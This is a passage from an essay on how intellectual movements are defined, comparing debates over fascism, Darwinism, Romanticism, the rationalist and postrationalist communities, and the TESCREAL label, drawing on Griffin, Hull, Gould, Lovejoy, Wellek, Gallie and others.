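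He has a political reason for preferring the new term. He argues that "fascism" makes people think of uniformed men attacking democracy from outside, although the original Fascists and Nazis grew within democratic institutions. He is right about the history, but people can use the word "fascism" without forgetting it. Griffin's definition, for example, allows for a fascist party that wins seats in parliament.

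*Fascism: The History of a Word* (Marcon, 2025) has one chapter on the search for a fascist minimum and another on the word's "unbearable fuzziness". The conclusion discusses the word's advantages as well as its disadvantages. In the University of Chicago Press's 2026 interview *Five Questions with Federico Marcon*, Marcon explains that his aims shifted while he was writing. He became more interested in how words change their meanings and how they then affect what historians see. He also suspects that much of the current debate about fascism distracts from the way new forms of authoritarianism draw on liberal democracy and capitalism.

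### Connections and inflation

Aristotle Kallis, a historian at Keele University, accepts that Griffin and others have shown fascism to be a distinct ideology, but thinks that classifying movements is not enough. In the 2025 exchange, he describes fascism as an assemblage of traditions, beliefs and hopes that people combine differently in different places. When Mussolini took office in 1922, hardly anyone abroad knew what he believed. Within days Hitler was enjoying being called "the Bavarian Mussolini" in the newspapers. In Romania the young Corneliu Codreanu welcomed the news from Italy because he was already an extreme nationalist. Kallis concludes that fascism made few real converts but gave people like Codreanu a sense of taking part in a common struggle.

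On this view, fascism was still taking shape when it left Italy, and contact between movements helped to form it. The local versions are therefore as much a part of its history as the Italian one. This view also gives a larger role to dictatorships that Griffin excludes, such as Franco's Spain. Griffin calls them "para-fascist" because army officers and established elites set them up to protect the social order and borrowed a fascist style without the revolution. Kallis instead emphasizes that these regimes were much closer to fascism than earlier conservatives had been. He thinks they may have done more to spread its appeal than Italy or Germany did, because they showed other conservatives that fascism was possible without the revolution.

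Connections have the advantage of leaving evidence, such as letters, visits and copied laws, but not every contact with fascism makes someone a fascist. Fascist ideas found readers in Britain and the United States, and Eco mentions that Mussolini convinced many liberal leaders in Europe that he was carrying out interesting reforms. To decide which contacts mattered, we have to know what people took from them and whether it was distinctively fascist. Kallis still needs something like Griffin's definition to do that.

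Griffin worried in 2025 that the word is losing its precision. George Orwell complained in 1944 that people applied it to almost anything, and Griffin adds "health fascists" and "fashion fascists" as newer examples. He objects in particular to calling two kinds of politics fascist. The first is parties such as the French National Rally and India's ruling BJP, which attack liberal values but work within elections. The second is dictatorships such as those of Iran and North Korea, which have abolished free elections, but that alone does not make them fascist. Jacobin's *The Trouble With Fascism Analogies* (2025) lists eleven variations on the word, among them "late fascism", "fossilized fascism" and "techno-fascism", and suggests that they barely hide a difficulty in understanding what is new about today's far right.

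This resembles the conceptual stretching that Sartori described, but scholars who stretch "democracy" to cover doubtful cases usually know that they are giving something up. With "fascism", the pressure to stretch comes partly from the word's force as a condemnation, which is greatest when people think of Auschwitz and would weaken if they thought of every strict official. However, we can warn that a word is being applied too widely only if we know how widely it should apply. Someone who rejects Griffin's definition may still think it is a mistake to call the National Rally fascist, but needs a reason other than that the definition excludes the party.

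### Was Japan fascist in the 1930s?

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, began a full-scale war with China in 1937 and allied itself with Germany and Italy in 1940. At home the police suppressed dissent, and schools taught reverence for a divine emperor. According to Marcon, in the first decades after the Second World War most Japanese historians called the regime fascist, while most British and American historians of Japan did not.

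The case for family resemblance is strong at first sight. In 1947 the political theorist Maruyama Masao lectured on what Japan shared with Italy and Germany. As Marcon reports it, his list includes hostility to liberal individualism, parliamentary politics and Marxism, a rejection of class struggle, foreign expansion, the glorification of war, and myths of race and nation. Maruyama also found features peculiar to Japan, such as the idea of the state as one family, a romantic view of village life and the promise to free Asia from European empires. In Eco's terms, the Japanese case adds these features to the Italian model and takes away others, namely the charismatic leader and a mass party that seized power.

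But a list drawn from the three allies should also be tested against other regimes. Russia under Nicholas II opposed liberalism, Marxism and parliamentary government, expanded into Manchuria, and encouraged a cult of Russian nationhood that went with violence against Jews. It had most of the features on Maruyama's list before Mussolini founded his movement. Anyone who calls Japan fascist because of this list should either call Nicholas's Russia fascist too or add a feature that distinguishes the two.

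Griffin thinks a political movement cannot be defined without a common core. In 2025 he wrote that a nationalist dictatorship is fascist only if its central mission is a social and cultural revolution to create a new type of human being, and that even wartime Japan fails this "stringent test". Japan's rulers governed under the constitution of 1889 and claimed to be defending an ancient order. The test gives a less obvious result for the young officers who led some 1,400 soldiers into central Tokyo on 26 February 1936 and murdered several leading statesmen. They wanted a "Shōwa Restoration", in which the emperor would sweep away corrupt politicians and businessmen. They may have been fascists by Griffin's definition if they meant a new Japan that would keep its ancient virtues, but not if they meant a return to an older order. The army put down the rising within four days, so their beliefs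 do not determine whether the state was fascist.

Marcon draws a similar distinction between "Fascism in Japan" and "Fascist Japan". Italian ideas circulated there, and the politician Nakano Seigō dressed his followers in black shirts, but that is different from having a fascist state. Marcon thinks one can explain the regime better without the word "fascism". Japan's democratic institutions were limited from the start, and private interests tied together the army, the bureaucracy, the parties and the large companies. A long war made this system more authoritarian without a successful coup or "march on Tokyo".

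Marcon and Griffin therefore give much the same account of events, and both decline to call Japan fascist, but for different reasons. Griffin could change his mind if someone found an official programme of revolutionary national rebirth. Marcon would treat such a programme as one more fact about Japan, and would still find it unclear what calling Japan "fascist" added.

| Approach | Was the Japanese state fascist? | What decides it |
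|---|---|---|
| Family resemblance, as in Eco | Probably | Many features in common with Italy and Germany |
| A core, as in Griffin | No | No official aim of revolutionary national rebirth |
| No generic concept, as in Marcon | The label does not help | Japan's own institutions and its war explain more |
| Connections, as in Kallis | Partly, depending on what it borrowed | What officials and activists took from abroad and how they changed it |

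The last approach can explain some things that Marcon's account of Japan's institutions leaves out. In 1940 the political parties dissolved, and the government set up a single national organisation, the Imperial Rule Assistance Association. The constitution of 1889 did not require this. Marcon himself cites research by Suzaki Shin'ichi on Japanese officials who looked to Nazi Germany, and much less to Italy, for ways of running the empire. A historian who refused to mention fascism would have trouble explaining why they studied those countries. But William Miles Fletcher, who studied the movement for a "New Order" behind the changes of 1940, found themes in common with European fascism but few similar institutions, and concluded that the state was not fascist.

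The British historian Jon Halliday argued that if Japan became a fascist country, "it must be possible to locate the transition". Maruyama placed it after the failed rising of 1936, when the army joined with bureaucrats, big business and the parties to impose what he called "fascism from above". Halliday doubted that there had been a transition, because it was not clear that the army had more political power in the 1930s than in the 1920s, or even before 1912. Cabinet records and army budgets can help to resolve this disagreement about Japan, whichever definition of fascism one prefers.

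## Is a movement still the same when its beliefs have changed? The case of Darwinism

Kallis studied fascism by tracing contacts, such as who encouraged whom and who copied which law. Over several generations, contacts like these form a lineage, in which ideas pass from person to person and may change on the way. A lineage can hold a movement together even if its members share no essence or general likeness. A woman is her great-grandmother's descendant because of three births, even if the two women have nothing else in common.

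Wittgenstein's phrase "family resemblance" makes this possibility easy to miss. The philosopher Hans Sluga has criticised him for failing to distinguish kinship, a causal tie, from likeness, which can arise by chance. Gert drew the same distinction in her dissertation, *The Role of Resemblance* (1991), and Mandelbaum had also thought that common ancestry makes a family.

Darwinism is a good case for testing whether descent can hold a movement together, because its history is well documented and its members have changed their minds about a great deal. Charles Darwin, who published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, thought that the effects of using or not using a body part could be inherited, which hardly any biologist now believes, and that species always change slowly, which many doubt. Yet biologists still argue over whether their own views are Darwinian. Gayon, in *History of Evolution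 Theories*, remarks that physicists have no comparable "Einsteinianism".

### Species and ideas as lineages

The American philosopher David Hull thought that Darwinism could survive the loss of any of its beliefs. In *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, Hull (1988) argues from biology, roughly as follows.

1. Gold is a kind of thing that can exist anywhere. Any atom with the right structure is gold, whatever its history.
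2. A species is different, because its members are joined by reproduction. A bird on another planet that looked exactly like a mallard would not be one.
3. A species is therefore a particular thing with a beginning and an end, like a person or a nation. Hull calls such things individuals.
4. An individual of this kind needs no essence. Every feature of a species can change over time, provided that each generation descends from the one before.
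5. Ideas also descend from one another, because people copy them from conversations, lectures and books. Scientists test them, and the results affect which ideas other scientists go on to copy.
6. Darwinism is therefore a lineage too, and no belief has to last throughout its history.

Hull says he takes "family resemblance" literally. Bradie (1991) explains in *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages* that, on this view, Darwinians are people who have learned from and dealt with one another in the right ways and need not share a core of beliefs.

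Hull also thinks that scientists at any one time agree less than they suppose. They usually say that everyone in their research group accepts certain basic principles, but when asked to write them down, their lists differ. Even when the same principle is on several lists, they may understand it differently. For example, biologists who classify organisms may all say that every large group must be "monophyletic", which roughly means descended from a single ancestor, but disagree about what this requires. Hull observes that when scientists speak of the essence of Darwinism, they tend to mean whatever they believe at the time.

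He accepts the surprising consequence that a "proposition can evolve into its contradictory", a line Abrantes and El-Hani quote from one of his books in *Gould, Hull, and the Individuation of Scientific Theories*. Bradie finds this hard to believe. He thinks that if a distant successor denies what the founder of a tradition asserted, it would be extremely odd to say that they hold the same view, or even belong to the same tradition.

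But even a small difference in belief can produce a contradiction. Someone who says that nearly all evolution is gradual contradicts someone who says that all of it is, and nobody would exclude either of them from Darwinism for this. Bradie's objection is strong only when the successor denies something important, so we need to know which beliefs are important.

Bradie also questions the biology. He imagines a stranger who rides into a town in the Old West, marries and has healthy children. If we discovered that the stranger had no human ancestors, would we say that he wasn't human? If not, likeness and the ability to interbreed matter as well as descent, even for species. Hull dismisses such stories as science fiction, and every known human has had human parents. But there is a real example of this kind in the history of ideas. In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, described something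 very like natural selection in an appendix to a book on timber for warships. Darwin had not read it when he worked out his own theory. Matthew's ideas resembled those of the Darwinians, but he had no part in starting their movement, and Hull's view explains why historians treat him as a forerunner rather than the founder.

### What the name "Darwinism" refers to

If every belief in a lineage can change, a list of beliefs cannot determine what the lineage's name refers to. Hull borrows a solution from biologists. When they think they have found a new species, they choose a specimen and attach the name to it. This "type specimen" does not have to be typical. Later biologists may redraw the boundaries of the species, but whichever species includes that specimen keeps the name.

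Hull suggests that something similar works for theories. We could attach the name "Darwinism" to Darwin's solution to a particular problem, such as his explanation of why the animals of the Galápagos Islands resemble those of South America. A later theory would belong to Darwinism if historians could trace its ideas back, step by step, to that explanation. Similarly, Hull says, "Moses" would still refer to Moses even if he had not done many of the things the Bible says he did.

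The history of the word "gene" is an example of such a chain. Darwin explained heredity by "pangenesis", a theory in which every part of the body sends out tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. In 1889 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries named his own units of heredity "pangens", and twenty years later the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen shortened the word to "gene". Hull groups all uses of these words together because each came from an earlier one, although the three men had different ideas about heredity.

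Hull doesn't claim that grouping by descent is always best. Carnivora is a branch of the tree of life that includes the giant panda, which lives almost entirely on bamboo, while "carnivorous" describes any animal that eats meat, including sharks. Biologists need both words, and there is no point in asking which is the true group of meat-eaters. Similarly, "Baroque" can refer to a period of European art or to anything in that style, including a house built last year.

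The type specimen fixes which species a name belongs to, but not where that species ends. Hull allows biologists to keep one name for a lineage however much it changes, or to divide the lineage into stages and name each one. We therefore cannot decide from descent alone whether to call a much-altered theory Darwinism or give it a new name.

### Gould's creationists

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that Hull's view led to absurdity. In *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), he imagined an unbroken chain of teachers and students leading from Darwin to present-day people who believed that each species had been created separately within six ordinary days. If descent were enough, their belief would count as Darwinism. In a passage that Abrantes and El-Hani quote, Gould insisted that having the right teachers was not enough to make him a Darwinian, and that he also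 had to understand and agree with certain ideas.

Abrantes and El-Hani reply that real lineages branch. Scientists who came to contradict most of what their colleagues believed would probably stop exchanging ideas with them. The lineage would then have split, much as a few birds blown to an island can give rise to a new species. They think Gould has looked at one moment in this split and mistaken it for a single theory that turns into its opposite.

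This is a reasonable account of how scientists behave, but it does not remove the difficulty. Gould could imagine that all the Darwinians changed their minds together, a little in each generation, so that no one ever broke away. On Hull's view, everything in a lineage can be replaced as long as the change is gradual and the lineage stays connected.

A better reply to Gould is that Hull is not forced to use the same name, because he lets us divide a lineage and name its parts separately. But if we gave the creationists a new name, it would be because they had given up evolution. So Gould is right that we sometimes need to look at beliefs, at least when deciding where one theory ends and another begins.

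Whether the consequence is absurd also depends on how we use the name. Puritans founded Harvard in 1636, partly to train ministers. It is still the same university, but nobody infers that its students are Puritans. A student who says "I am a Puritan", however, tells us something about her beliefs. "Darwinism" can name a tradition, like "Harvard", or a set of beliefs, like "Puritanism". Hull describes the tradition, and Gould explains what people commit themselves to when they call themselves Darwinians.

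The argument also shows that intellectual descent, unlike kinship, depends partly on likeness. A child is her mother's daughter however little they resemble each other. But Samuel Wilberforce, the bishop of Oxford, read the *Origin* and attacked it in a review, and that did not make him a Darwinian. An intellectual descendant of Darwin has to adopt some of his ideas. Hull's own definition of a replicator, the thing that is copied in a lineage, requires it to pass on its structure "largely intact". Abrantes and El-Hani accept that each step needs some similarity, although the first and last members of a lineage may have none. Such a lineage is like the chains of overlapping features that Wittgenstein and Eco described, except that each link also requires one person to have learned from another.

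### Agency, efficacy and scope

Gould accepted that a Darwinian theory must descend from Darwin's, but he thought a core of ideas must also persist. He was willing to call this core an essence, and defined it as the smallest set of propositions so important to a theory that the whole theory would fail if they were false. For Darwinism he began with natural selection, the process in which organisms with useful inherited differences leave more offspring, so those differences become more common. He added three principles about how selection works.

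- **Agency** concerns what selection acts on. Darwin's answer was individual organisms. A faster wolf catches more prey and has more cubs, whether or not this helps wolves as a species.
- **Efficacy** concerns what selection can achieve. Darwin thought that it does more than remove the unfit. By preserving one small improvement after another, it gradually builds new features such as eyes.
- **Scope** concerns how much selection explains. Darwin thought that the small changes we can observe within a species, continued over millions of years, would account for the whole history of life.

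These principles clearly exclude the six-day creationists, but they also make it hard to count Gould as a Darwinian. Gayon explains that Gould rejected all three in their simple form. Gould thought that selection also acts on whole species, that the way embryos develop limits what selection can produce, and that small changes alone do not explain the whole history of life. He held this last belief partly because of mass extinction. Diatoms, a kind of single-celled algae, survived the catastrophe that killed the dinosaurs better than other plankton because they could lie dormant. They had evolved this ability long before, as an adaptation to cold water, so it was luck that it helped them survive.

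Even Darwin did not hold the principles strictly. He explained sterile worker ants by their usefulness to the colony, which comes close to saying that selection acts on groups. He also wrote that selection was the main cause of change but not the only one.

If the core consists of Darwin's answers in their strict form, neither Gould nor Darwin was quite a Darwinian. A core consisting only of the questions is too weak, because it would include someone who answers that selection does nothing at all. Gould compared the theory to a coral, with natural selection as the trunk and the three principles as the main branches. Cutting through the trunk would kill the theory, but later biologists may cut the branches short and let them grow again in new directions. On this picture, there seems to be a usable core smaller than Gould's three principles suggest. A Darwinian has to believe that selection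 builds new features, but may disagree with Darwin about what selection acts on and how much it explains.

### Does research need a hard core?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos had earlier proposed that every scientific research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members protect from criticism. When a prediction fails, they change other assumptions instead. For example, when Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept his law of gravitation and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They found Neptune in 1846. On Lakatos's view, a programme remains the same as long as its hard core does.

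Hull objects that people can identify hard cores only in retrospect, as Lakatos himself admitted. While research is under way, scientists disagree about which ideas are essential. Later one version wins, and everyone forgets the others. Abrantes and El-Hani quote Hull's stronger remark that the only programmes with an essence are those that "fall stillborn from the press or degenerate into ideologies".

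In *Between Hull and a Hard Core*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Lowe (2007) argues against Hull that a research programme has a kind of core. He argues that a programme exists to guide people towards answers to certain families of questions. It can do this only if its tenets fit together, so it must keep some of the most important ones. He adds that programmes with such a core can still evolve, because Hull considers only one pattern of evolution, in which a single lineage changes without branching.

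Lowe is right that research needs guidance. A young biologist told only that Darwinism could mean anything would not know what to work on next. But although researchers need some shared tenets at any one time, it doesn't follow that the *same* tenets must last. A country always needs a government, but it can change governments many times and remain the same country. To show that a particular belief had to last, Lowe would have to show that Darwin's questions could not be studied without it.

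Thomas Kuhn called the solved problems from which students learn a science "exemplars". Hull used exemplars as type specimens, to fix what a name refers to, and said they need not be good examples of anything. He also thought they help scientists move from one system of ideas to another. Abrantes and El-Hani propose that exemplars can also guide research, as Kuhn thought. A student who has learned Darwin's explanation of the Galápagos animals will know to begin studying another group of islands by looking for similar species on the nearest mainland. She can do this without accepting any official list of Darwinian beliefs.

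This idea combines much of Hull and Gould, because exemplars pass from teacher to student and also limit what the student is likely to try. Abrantes and El-Hani admit they have only sketched it. Historians could test it by checking whether the same solved problems appear in textbooks generation after generation, and whether biologists who learned from them went on to do similar work.

### What has lasted since Darwin

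Gayon agrees with Gould that descent does not fully explain why biologists keep returning to Darwin. He thinks the structure of Darwin's theory has lasted more than any particular belief in it. Gayon divides the theory, which Darwin called "descent with modification through natural selection", into two parts. Descent with modification describes the pattern of life's history, and natural selection explains how the pattern came about. Darwin told the American botanist Asa Gray in 1863 that selection mattered much less than whether species had been created or modified.

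The *Origin*'s only illustration is a branching tree, from which Gayon extracts eight claims. They include the claims that species change slowly, often split, and then grow ever further apart. Biologists accepted the general idea of such a tree very quickly, but have since seriously challenged four of the eight claims. Bacteria, for example, pass genes to unrelated bacteria as well as to their offspring, so parts of the tree look more like a net. Gayon regards the challenged claims as simplifications rather than outright errors.

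Darwin defended natural selection in two stages. He first argued that it probably exists, based on plant and animal breeding and the struggle for limited food and space. He then tried to show that it explains many separate kinds of facts, including the order of fossils and the distribution of species around the world. Gayon thinks research on evolution has kept this division. Some biologists study how selection works in living populations, while others ask how much of the history of life it explains.

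This account explains convincingly why Darwin still seems relevant to people who disagree with him, but it is less useful for deciding who is a Darwinian. The French anatomist Louis Vialleton, whom Gayon describes as thoroughly anti-Darwinian, redrew the family tree of mammals in 1929 as a bush, with parallel stems that all start at about the same height. He thought major new types of animal appeared suddenly and the gradual change of species was superficial. Vialleton was working on a question Darwin had set, but only to show that Darwin had answered it wrongly.

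### Who was a Darwinian in 1900?

For about seventy years after 1859, most biologists who criticised natural selection doubted either that it happened or that it could produce adaptations. Their doubts were reasonable, because nobody had a good theory of heredity. Nearly all of them accepted evolution, but many explained it in other ways. Some thought animals passed on improvements acquired during their lives, a view called neo-Lamarckism after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Others thought species changed in fixed directions because of forces inside the organism, or that new species appeared in sudden jumps.

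In Britain the sharpest quarrel was between William Bateson, who believed that evolution proceeds by jumps, and the "biometricians" Raphael Weldon and Karl Pearson, who studied small differences statistically. Weldon measured shore crabs in Plymouth Sound to find out which survived as the water became muddier. Bateson collected cases of sudden variation, such as extra fingers, and after 1900 he championed Gregor Mendel's newly rediscovered work on heredity in peas. Both sides thought Bateson's Mendelian approach was incompatible with the biometricians' work. Hull has called the dispute an "inexplicable embarrassment", because biologists later found that the two approaches fitted together very well.

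Historians have usually described Bateson as a non-Darwinian. Nordmann, in *Darwinians at War*, asks what this could mean. In 1890 Bateson said he intended "to pursue Darwin's problems and to employ Darwin's methods". He believed that selection acts on variation, and he complained more about Darwin's followers than about Darwin himself. But he denied that selection was the main reason species are distinct.

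Defining Darwinism as gradual evolution by the selection of small differences excludes Bateson. It also excludes Darwin's cousin Francis Galton, who, like Bateson, thought evolution needed larger steps, though historians generally regard him as a firm Darwinian. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined Darwinism as the theory that selection is the *only* factor that gives evolution a direction. Nordmann points out that this would exclude Darwin too. Bateson would probably fail Gould's test of efficacy, because he did not think selection had built the differences between species.

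On Hull's view, Bateson can belong to the Darwinian lineage because his ideas came from Darwin through people like Galton. Yet Hull also wrote that the early followers of Mendel "found themselves in opposition to the Darwinians". He can consistently say both because he tracks groups of scientists separately from the ideas they pass on. Weldon and Pearson belonged to a circle that had claimed Darwin's name, and Bateson did not.

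Nordmann prefers to count as Darwinians everyone who contributed to the research Darwin began. The quarrel then becomes a dispute among Darwinians about how to continue his work. This explains why the two sides argued so fiercely and why each could appeal to something in the *Origin*. But the definition is very broad. If evolutionary biologists after Darwin were all working on his problems, then the neo-Lamarckians were Darwinians too, even though they chose a different name to show that they were not.

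The American neo-Lamarckians are also awkward for a simple theory of descent. Two of their leaders, Alpheus Hyatt and Alpheus Packard, had studied at Harvard under Louis Agassiz, who believed that God had created each species separately. Both became evolutionists, so the change from creationism to evolution took a single generation, almost the reverse of Gould's story. Hyatt even kept one of Agassiz's favourite ideas, that the growth of an individual animal runs parallel to the sequence of fossils. Yet no one calls Hyatt a creationist because of who taught him, since the word refers to a belief he had given up.

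Many people at the time also used "Darwinism" to name a belief. In 1907 the American zoologist Vernon Kellogg reminded his readers that it meant natural selection, not evolution in general. In that sense Darwinism was in trouble around 1900, while evolution was not. Someone who heard that a biologist was a Darwinian in Kellogg's sense could predict what the biologist thought about selection, but in Nordmann's sense they could predict little more than that the biologist worked on evolution.

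The two sides had no reason to keep quarrelling once mathematicians and biologists combined their approaches. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many of Mendel's factors, each with a small effect, would together produce the kind of smooth variation that the biometricians had measured. By the 1930s genetics had made it possible to test Darwin's hypothesis of selection properly. Julian Huxley had good reason to call this period a "rebirth of Darwinism", since biologists had again come to believe that natural selection was the main cause of adaptation. The theory's ancestry alone does not explain why he chose Darwin's name over Mendel's, because it descends from Mendel as much as from Darwin.

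## When several doctrines share a label, are they one movement?

Romanticism has no single founder, whereas biologists who disagreed about Darwinism could agree that it started with Darwin. The name usually covers European literature, art and thought from about the 1790s to the 1840s, including poets who never met, wrote in different languages and took opposite sides in politics. Scholars have long disagreed over whether it was one movement or several.

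### Lovejoy and Wellek on Romanticism

Arthur Lovejoy, an American philosopher and historian of ideas, argued in *On the Discrimination of Romanticisms* (1924) that Romanticism was several movements. He noted that other scholars had traced it to Rousseau, to Kant and to the serpent in the Garden of Eden. He concluded that the word "has come to mean so many things that, by itself, it means nothing", and advised scholars to use it in the plural.

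As evidence, Lovejoy compared writers whom historians call Romantic. In his English poem *The Enthusiast* (1744), Joseph Warton preferred wild nature to gardens, and Shakespeare's "warblings wild" to Joseph Addison's correct verse. Friedrich Schlegel, who made "romantic" a literary slogan in Germany in the 1790s, admired complex, self-conscious art that could treat even itself with irony. In France, Chateaubriand set a novel in the American wilderness but said he did not share Rousseau's enthusiasm for savages, and he thought writers had to follow the rules of their art. Lovejoy considered the contrast between Warton's preference for nature and Schlegel's preference for conscious art one of the sharpest in modern taste.

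Lovejoy allowed that all the Romanticisms might have something in common, but he wrote that nobody had clearly shown what it was and that scholars should not assume it existed. This is close to Wittgenstein's later advice to look and see. Lovejoy also thought that each Romanticism was an unstable compound of ideas, joined more by association than by logic, so even "German Romanticism" might need dividing.

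The Czech-American scholar René Wellek replied in *The Concept of "Romanticism" in Literary History* (1949). He found that the major poets of Germany, England and France had three things in common in their poetry and their beliefs about the world. They regarded imagination as a creative power that gives insight into reality. They saw nature as a living whole rather than a machine. And they wrote in symbols and myths, which earlier poets had mostly used as ornament. Wellek also argued that these three features support one another. If nature is alive and has a meaning, symbols can reveal that meaning, and the poet needs imagination to find the symbols.

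Wellek knew that no English poet of the period had called himself a Romantic, but he did not think this mattered, since people can share a view without having a name for it. He also admitted exceptions, such as Byron, who held the Romantic view of imagination only now and then. William Blake is hard to fit into Wellek's account because he wrote that natural objects weakened and deadened his imagination, while Wordsworth thought nature had formed his. Blake fits only if the Romantic view of nature amounts to little more than rejecting Isaac Newton's mechanical universe.

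Lovejoy's examples are far apart in time. Warton's poem appeared half a century before Schlegel's essays, so Wellek could treat Warton as a forerunner. Wellek chose poets whom critics already called Romantic, a weakness shared by Griffin's evidence about fascism. But Wellek also compared his poets with the writers before them, who mostly lacked the three views.

Lovejoy and Wellek disagree less than they seem to, because poets can share a view of imagination and still differ on much else. In 1799 the German poet Novalis wrote longingly of a Europe united under the medieval Church, and in 1811 Oxford expelled Percy Shelley over a pamphlet defending atheism. If Wellek is right, a reader who knows only that both were Romantics can guess what each thought a poem was for. The reader can't guess their religion the same way, so Lovejoy's warning that the label covers different doctrines still applies.

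### Gallie's contested concepts

Lovejoy wanted to end a confusion by dividing up a word. The Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some quarrels over words should continue. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagined a bowling league that has no agreed way of scoring. One team bowls fast, another relies on spin, and each has supporters who call it the true champions and try to win over the rest. Gallie thought that people argue about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life in a similar way. He gave seven conditions for such a concept:

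1. It names something people value, so applying it is a form of praise.
2. The thing valued is complex.
3. People can rank its parts differently in explaining why it is valuable.
4. It can change in ways that nobody could have predicted.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All sides trace the concept to an exemplar, an original achievement whose authority they accept.
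7. The competition plausibly helps to keep that achievement alive or to develop it.

The obvious objection is that the two sides may be using different concepts. An American and an Englishman who argue about the greatest football team may be thinking of different games. Gallie added the last two conditions partly to meet this objection. On his view, Catholics and Protestants argue about the same thing because both claim to follow the example of Jesus and the first Christians.

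We can test whether a quarrel is only about a word by giving each side its own word. The football argument ends as soon as one man says "soccer". Catholics and Protestants already have separate names and still disagree about which is more faithful to the early Church.

However, people may not all accept the same exemplar. For democracy, Gallie named only a long tradition of demands for greater equality, which he allowed might be several independent traditions. Someone who thinks democracy is mainly about limits on government may not accept that tradition as the exemplar. The philosopher Ernest Gellner complained that Gallie wrote as if a true and uncontested version always lay in the background. If two people agree on an exemplar, they are arguing about the same history, but they may still disagree about what mattered in it.

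Gallie's account does not fit every contested label. "Fascist" was once a word of praise among Mussolini's followers, but most people who argue about it now want to avoid the name rather than earn it. Romanticism fits better in some ways, though Lovejoy and Wellek were scholars classifying earlier writers, and neither claimed to be Schlegel's heir.

### The rationalist community

A movement can also form around a place. The rationalist community is made up of people who want to reason better and who mostly met through blogs. In *Rat Traps*, the writer Sheon Han traces it to the comments on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in thinking. One of the blog's main contributors, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, started the website LessWrong in 2009. His long series of essays, the Sequences, became the community's founding text. Many members settled around Berkeley, California.

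In 2016 Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and the community's best-known blogger after Yudkowsky, tried to say what makes someone a rationalist. An interest in being rational is not enough, because plenty of outsiders share it. Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, does not work either, because many transhumanists are not rationalists and many rationalists do not hold that belief. He also rejected Bayesianism, using probability theory to revise beliefs as evidence comes in, since nearly everyone agrees that it is useful for some things and not others.

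Alexander joked that a rationalist must be someone who believes Yudkowsky is "the rightful caliph". His serious answer was that rationalists are a tribe, like Sunni or Shia Muslims. They began with some differences from other people, found a rallying flag and developed a culture. They met through LessWrong, and they tend to befriend, work with and date one another.

Alexander's counterexamples show that none of these beliefs defines the group on its own, but a combination might still be typical of it. Other members have drawn up lists that include materialism, utilitarianism (the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being) and opposition to death. But people's beliefs don't always match their social ties. Members use "rationalist-adjacent" for people who enjoy the parties but agree with few or none of these positions. Han read the Sequences and followed the blogs for years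 without ever wanting to attend a meetup.

The community has a reputation for being libertarian. But in a 2024 survey of Alexander's readers, which Han considers the closest thing to a census, only about 20 per cent called themselves libertarian, while about 35 per cent chose liberal and 30 per cent social democratic. Han suggests that such reputations last partly because anyone can join, so a few members who take extreme writers seriously can come to represent everyone else.

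### Postrationalists

Some members of this community later called themselves postrationalists. In *A Short History of Postrationality*, Gordon Seidoh Worley, who helped to start the group, dates it to a house party in Berkeley in 2014 or 2015. He and two friends talked there about the psychologist Robert Kegan, who studied how adults' ways of understanding themselves develop, and then formed a reading group. They had noticed that many of their friends had attended workshops on rationality but were not much better at reaching their goals. Worley thinks these friends lacked "integration", which means living what they had worked out and not just reasoning about it.

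Worley defines postrationality as something built on top of the rationalist community. The books they read would not be enough on their own to tell the two groups apart, since the postrationalist reading group in Berkeley studied *Impro*, Keith Johnstone's book on improvised theatre, which Han lists among the rationalists' favourites. Descent from the rationalist community would not be enough to identify postrationalists either, because the Berkeley group soon joined up with readers of the blog Ribbonfarm, who had reached similar ideas without passing through that community.

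Worley almost immediately regretted coining the word "postrationality". To an outsider, a postrationalist who has mastered careful reasoning and found its limits may sound just like someone who never cared for reasoning. So calling oneself a postrationalist is weak evidence of being one in Worley's sense.

When Worley gave this history as a talk, a listener raised the common objection that Yudkowsky describes rationality as the art of winning, so anything that works would already be rationality. This is close to the kind of dispute Gallie described. Both sides value the same thing and start from the same essays, and giving them separate names does not settle whether people who want to reach their goals need better reasoning or something else. One could test that by following people who try each method, but Worley offers only his impression of his friends.

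He also says that a typical rationalist is "secretly a logical positivist", by which he means someone who thinks we could give a complete mathematical account of the world. He admits that many rationalists explicitly deny this, but he thinks they act as if it were true. That may be so in some cases, but he would need to show what they would have done differently if they had meant their denial.

### Seven movements in one word

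Rationalists chose their own name. In 2023 two critics gave a name to rationalism and six other movements together. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres called them "TESCREAL", after their initials:

- **Transhumanism**, described above.
- **Extropianism**, an early form of organised transhumanism that flourished around 1990.
- **Singularitarianism**, which expects and welcomes a moment when technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, advances beyond our understanding.
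- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, which hopes that humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism**, meaning the ideas of the rationalist community.
- **Effective altruism**, which uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism**, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, presents the idea as an explanation of why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do any mental task a person can. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper that Gebru and Torres published in 2024. Torres had already made the case in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Together, the two pieces give these reasons for grouping the seven doctrines.

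1. **Descent.** Each movement grew out of earlier ones, and the first grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who had written of a rebirth of Darwinism, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
2. **People.** The same individuals shaped several of the movements. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, were both early Extropians, and both became leading voices on the dangers of AI.
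3. **Hopes and fears about the end of history.** Members expect technology to bring either a paradise of immortal beings among the stars or human extinction. Torres compares this to a religion, and adds that many members believe they are literally saving the world.
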